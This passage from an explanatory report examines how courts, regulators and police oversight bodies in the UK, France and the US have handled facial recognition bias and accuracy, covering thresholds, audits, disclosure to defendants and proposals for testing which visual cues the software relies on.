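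The other candidates' photographs and scores could help show which cues the software used. If the top ten candidates had different noses but the same beard, the defence would have a reason to test beards. The edited search image matters because an edit can add or remove a cue. However, the defence couldn't test a suspicion with documents alone. Somebody would have to run altered photographs through the same software.

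Other American courts have been less willing to order disclosure. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court upheld a conviction although the defendant had never received the other photographs that the search returned. It did so because he couldn't show that the photographs would have helped him, but it is hard for a defendant to show this without seeing them.

Judges may also not know that the police used face recognition. In January 2025, a judge in a Cleveland murder case excluded evidence from a home search. The police had relied on a match from Clearview AI, a company that searches faces collected from the web, but had not mentioned the match in their warrant application. Prosecutors appealed.

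### The Bridges judgment

In the leading British case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal found the deployments unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

The court also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. Anil Jain, one of the researchers who listed the choice of features as an open problem in the field, gave expert evidence for Bridges. He couldn't assess the software for bias because the supplier kept information about its training data confidential.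 The judges understood the commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the force still had to meet its duty and couldn't delegate it.

The force had analysed its alerts by sex and ethnicity. But the system deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert, so nobody could calculate what share of each group it had flagged. The force also argued that an officer checked every match. The court didn't accept this as a substitute for testing the software, since people misidentify others too.

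The court didn't find that the software was biased, and it didn't order the supplier to disclose anything. Its ruling puts pressure on vendors indirectly, because a force that uses a system it can't get tested risks acting unlawfully. But the police can meet much of this duty by commissioning tests that measure error rates for each group, such as the National Physical Laboratory's. The judgment doesn't require them to find out which cues cause any gap between groups.

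### The planned British law

The British government intends to replace this mixture of case law, data protection rules and guidance with a statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

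The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the technology must undergo rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The regulator would help develop a statutory code of practice for police, and businesses would have a separate code. In extreme cases, the Home Office says, the regulator could take enforcement action that might lead a court to issue an injunction against a force. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* goes further and describes the regulator as having the power to pause deployments.

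The rules for businesses are less settled. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wants the private-sector code to be mandatory (Biometric Update, *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*).

None of this was law by late November 2026. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, dated 17 November 2026, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but was still waiting for the government to present the Police Reform Bill to Parliament. He asked what audit powers the new body would have, whether it would have enough money and expertise, and who would decide whether a technology was acceptable.

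The announcements don't say whether the regulator could demand match scores, templates or weights, or whether a bias test has to include more than error rates. The Home Office describes its new algorithm for retrospective searches as proven to be "without bias". Comparing error rates can't support such a broad claim, because gaps between groups can change with the threshold and the watchlist. Parliament could make the promised tests more informative by giving the regulator the right to submit its own images to the deployed version of any police system and see the scores. The regulator could then run counterfactual tests without requiring vendors to reveal their weights.

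## What have oversight bodies checked so far?

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited more than half a dozen police forces that use facial recognition. The police inspectorate has examined searches of custody photographs, a French committee has evaluated behaviour detection, and the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against a pharmacy chain. None has reported changing a single cue to see whether a score or alert changed.

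### Five audits and 107 recommendations

The ICO published its first audit, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, in August 2025. Audits of Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester followed. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* (August 2026) lists 107 recommendations across the five audits. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the software, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. A demonstration shows how officers use a system, but it reveals little about the system's errors unless the auditor chooses the images. When the ICO (2025) published the first audit, it said that its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information, "rather than a detailed assessment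 of the technology".

The ICO rated police forces' procedures. It gave South Wales and Gwent a high level of assurance that their procedures complied with data protection law. It gave Greater Manchester's retrospective searches only "limited" assurance, because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who did what. The force ran 5,290 facial searches of that database in 2023–24, according to figures that the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) obtained from the Home Office.

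The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the technology's design, the training data or the watchlist. A force can check the makeup of its own watchlist, but it would need the vendor's cooperation to examine the design or the training data.

The ICO's published summary of the first audit listed each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches, but gave no specifics, Computer Weekly reported. Readers can't tell whether any recommendation concerned the software's accuracy.

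Still, some governance findings concern who can be falsely matched. According to Sampson's *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, one police force was keeping custody photographs of people without a charge or conviction for longer than the rules allow. A search can only return someone whose photograph is in the database, so deleting these photographs would protect the people in them from false matches, whatever cues the network uses.

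The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police, published in November 2026, produced another 29 recommendations, 11 on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective facial recognition. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the three urgent ones all concerned retrospective searches. The ICO rated both uses "reasonable", but couldn't confirm that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep search images.

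Staff also told the auditors that they search the national database only when the force's own system, Reveal, finds nothing, but the ICO found the documentation of this process lacking. Anyone rerunning a disputed match would first need to find out which of the two systems produced it. The question could come up often, because the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 facial searches of the national database in 2023–24.

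### Essex borrows a threshold

Essex Police began regular deployments of live facial recognition in August 2024. In their equality impact assessment, they promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above", saying that false positives were equitable across groups at that level. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* traced the figure to the National Physical Laboratory's tests of NEC's software. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use that software, but Essex Police use Corsight's, which has its own scale.

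The force doesn't seem to have kept to the borrowed figure either. Jennings reports in the revised assessment that the threshold was 55, on a scale from 1 to 100, in every deployment.

The rest of the evidence came from the supplier. The assessment cited a US Department of Homeland Security test as showing that Corsight performed equally well for all groups, but that test covered correct identifications, not false ones. The assessment also quoted the "bias differential" of 0.0006. However, Computer Weekly found on NIST's website that the group with the most false matches had 113 times as many as the group with the fewest, and that at least 21 other algorithms had a smaller ratio. Corsight called the article partial and misleading, but didn't say which facts were wrong.

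By 16 January 2025, Essex Police had neither carried out nor commissioned a formal test of the system. Jennings points out that no nationally agreed standard existed and nobody offered an approved test until very recently, so each force had to ask its supplier for whatever evidence there was. That is a fair complaint about national policy, but it doesn't explain why Essex Police relied on results for a different company's product. The court in Bridges had also already ruled that forces couldn't delegate their equality duty.

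### Essex pauses and starts again

The force then commissioned independent tests, as the ICO would later ask everyone to do. The Cambridge study arrived first and showed that the system identified Black participants more often than others. The force stopped its deployments, the last of which was on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The ICO audited the force that November, while the system was out of use. On its public page about the audit, *Essex Police* (2026), the ICO says only that the audit took place with the force's consent, but in the audit document it told the force to reduce the risks before resuming deployments.

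Accounts of the pause differ. Biometric Update, citing a company announcement, says the force paused for the ICO's audit. The ICO and the force both say the pause came before the audit, after the force identified possible problems with accuracy and bias. That order means a commissioned test, rather than the audit, exposed the problem.

The National Physical Laboratory's report came three months after Cambridge's and found no significant bias at a threshold of 55. Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, how to interpret the two reports. By the force's account, he advised against setting the threshold below 50 except in exceptional circumstances, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Lowering it to 51 would find another 1.7% of listed people, but he doubted that this was worth a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

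The second figure appears to be based on a far larger watchlist than Essex uses. At the laboratory's rates for 180,000 images, lowering the threshold to 51 would add about 0.21 percentage points to the false alert rate, close to the adviser's figure. With Essex's average list of 2,000 images, the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or roughly one extra false alert per 40,000 passers-by, which is one every two or three deployments. The force might still decide against the lower threshold, particularly because the laboratory found significant differences between groups at 50, but it should weigh the figure for its own watchlist.

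Meanwhile, Essex Police say that their software provider has confirmed "advancements to reduce disparity" and is working on more. The force does not mention any independent test of the changed version. Both published studies began before these changes, so they cannot show whether the gap for Black people has narrowed or whether the network now uses different cues.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. According to the company announcement, 353,000 scans since then have produced no false matches. This is almost no evidence that the changes helped, because at the earlier rate of four false matches in 2.59 million scans, there would be about a 58% chance of seeing none.

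### A threshold raised and lowered

Decisions about the Police National Database affect many more people. Police forces across the UK search its roughly 19 million custody photographs. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the database's Cognitec algorithm was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the search image showed a woman, a Black person or somebody aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, but lowered it again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

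The council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and reduced it later the same month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises the police inspectorate's report.

At the higher threshold, 14% of searches returned a potential match, down from 56%. Police ran around 250,000 searches in 2024, so about 105,000 fewer would have returned a potential match that year. The council's documents describe this as a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Only correct matches are useful, and these fell along with false ones, but no published figure separates the two.

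Many of the lost candidates were probably wrong, because false matches become more common as a database grows, and this database is about a hundred times the size of the laboratory's. The council could have taken a few hundred searches that lost their candidates and checked how many of those candidates investigators had confirmed by other means. It didn't do that check, so it gave up a measured reduction in bias without knowing how large the benefit would be.

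The ICO learned of the bias in late November 2025, after going more than a year without being told. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police had run roughly 300,000 searches in the meantime.

The ICO had also completed its first audit during that period, giving South Wales Police a high level of assurance. The force had run 1,727 facial searches of the national database in 2023–24. The rating may have been right for the force's procedures, but the auditors didn't know that police chiefs had recorded a serious fault in the algorithm. Auditors who work from documents depend on others to provide the right ones. A regulator that could submit its own test images might have found the fault without being told, because the gaps between groups were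 very large at some thresholds.

In August 2026 the ICO said it was monitoring cases where incorrect matches had harmed people, and that it might still take regulatory action.

### Did the bias lead to wrongful arrests?

After the ICO learned of the bias, the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published a report with 16 recommendations that November. The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

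For some arrests, an inspector could work out whether the council's return to the lower threshold made a difference. If a search returned an innocent man whose score fell between the two thresholds, the higher one would have excluded him, so the council's reversal helped put him under suspicion. The inspector would need only his score and the two thresholds. The council and the Home Office have refused to say which threshold is in use, and the inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to evaluate what the searches contributed to investigations.

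Even with that score, the inspector would know only that the setting mattered. To find out why an innocent man scored so high, someone would have to edit the search image and rerun the search.

### The case for human review

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm decides nothing, because an operator and an investigator review every potential match and must look for other evidence before acting. It says these safeguards predate the laboratory's report and that police have since reissued the training and guidance. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe.

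The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood that a match needs corroboration. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that some less experienced investigators didn't know a match is intelligence and not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The Home Office separately surveyed 779 database users. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year, and about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the shares among all eligible users could be quite different.

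Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, draws a harsher conclusion. It says officers treat matches as proof, forces don't log their searches, and police continue to use settings they know are biased. It cites the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours. The inspectorate's own summary, HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use them appropriately. It credits the police with taking steps against bias but warns that they need to do more to prevent wrongful arrests.

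Human review probably stops most false candidates from becoming suspects, although nobody has published how many. But it doesn't remove a gap in errors between groups. Suppose 1,000 searches for Black women return 100 wrong candidates, 1,000 searches for white women return ten, and reviewers reject 90% of the wrong candidates in both groups. Ten Black women and one white woman remain under suspicion. Review has cut the number of errors tenfold, but the ratio between the groups is the same. That ratio would shrink only if reviewers were better at spotting wrong candidates among Black women than among white women.

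### Behaviour detection in France

France allowed police and transport operators to test behaviour detection around the 2024 Olympics. The law prohibited facial recognition and permitted eight kinds of alert, including abandoned objects, fallen people and movement against the flow of a crowd. An independent committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, evaluated the trial and reported in January 2025.

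The committee found that performance varied greatly with the task and the site. The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but bad at detecting abandoned luggage. The railway operator SNCF counted 270 luggage alerts, of which about 62% were false and only 21 were of real interest.

This was closer to an audit of cues than anything the ICO did, because operators looked at what had set off the alerts. Some false alerts came from fixed objects such as benches, which suggests that the software responded to the shape of a stationary object, whether or not it had an owner. The committee didn't test this by changing the scene. An auditor could easily do so by leaving a suitcase, a box and a folded pushchair on the same spot in turn.

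The trial's legal basis expired in March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April. The government then included a new extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, has inspected the use of BriefCam, a program that searches recorded video for people and vehicles by their appearance and can also match faces. The inspections followed press reports in 2023 that the national police had used the program for years without declaring it. In December 2024, CNIL issued formal notices to the Interior Ministry and several municipalities. The notices concerned legal compliance, including missing documents, and did not address what the software responds to. In January 2025, an administrative court in Grenoble ruled that the town of Moirans was using BriefCam unlawfully.

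### Rite Aid

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid shows that a regulator can bring a case over a surveillance system without knowing any of the cues it uses. The American pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to alert staff to people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023, the Commission alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers.

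The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid rested mostly on the precautions the company had failed to take with its facial recognition system. Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards, and filled its watchlist with poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones. Failing to take reasonable precautions against harm can be enough to violate American consumer protection law.

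The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black or Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. Because this compares shops by neighbourhood, the difference could come from the watchlist images, the cameras or the way the network processes faces. The Commission didn't need to identify the cause to argue that the company should have investigated.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. As a result, no court tested the evidence. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order now matters mainly as a precedent for other retailers.

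### Too few auditors, too few records

British police are supposed to check their own work as well. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its retrospective search files. LBC gives the results for England and Wales:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
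| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

It is accurate but a little unfair to say that only two forces audited the correct number, since ten others audited more than the rules require. The categories add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, so it seems that 12 forces met the minimum and 31 either did not or couldn't show that they had.

The minimum is also too low to find rare errors. Several forces run fewer than 1,000 searches a year, so they have to audit fewer than ten. Two run more than 25,000, so they have to audit at least 250 each. If one search in 1,000 led to action against the wrong person, a force that audited 250 files would have about a 22% chance of including such a case, compared with 1% for a force that audited ten. Choosing files at random makes sense for checking paperwork, but an auditor looking for wrongful suspicion should start with searches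 that led to an arrest or an interview.

Auditing which cues a model uses requires records that police forces often don't have. The ICO has recommended comprehensive logging of facial recognition use. A log that records only that a search took place would not be enough to rerun a disputed match.

Suitable test images are scarce too. The laboratory tested Corsight's software on the same 2022 footage it had used for NEC's, which Essex Police describe as an advantage because the results are comparable. Reuse also saves the cost of filming hundreds of volunteers again. But nobody planned the footage as a test of cues, in which each person would walk past once with a hat and once without. To run such a test, the laboratory would have to edit the video or bring volunteers back.

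Regulators and police forces also depend on suppliers' willingness to take part. Vendors choose whether to submit software to NIST, and as of May 2025 Corsight had not done so since mid-2022. Essex Police get Corsight's software through a contract with Digital Barriers, so both companies might have to agree to a request for weights or templates. The force told Computer Weekly that its contract requires the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. Such a clause largely lets the supplier choose the tests, unless it also gives the police or a regulator the right to run their own.

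Software updates limit how long any result remains useful. The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national facial recognition system, which the inspectorate wants in place by December 2027. The new algorithm may well treat groups more equally, but anyone contesting an arrest that began with a Cognitec match will still need someone to have kept a working copy of the old software.
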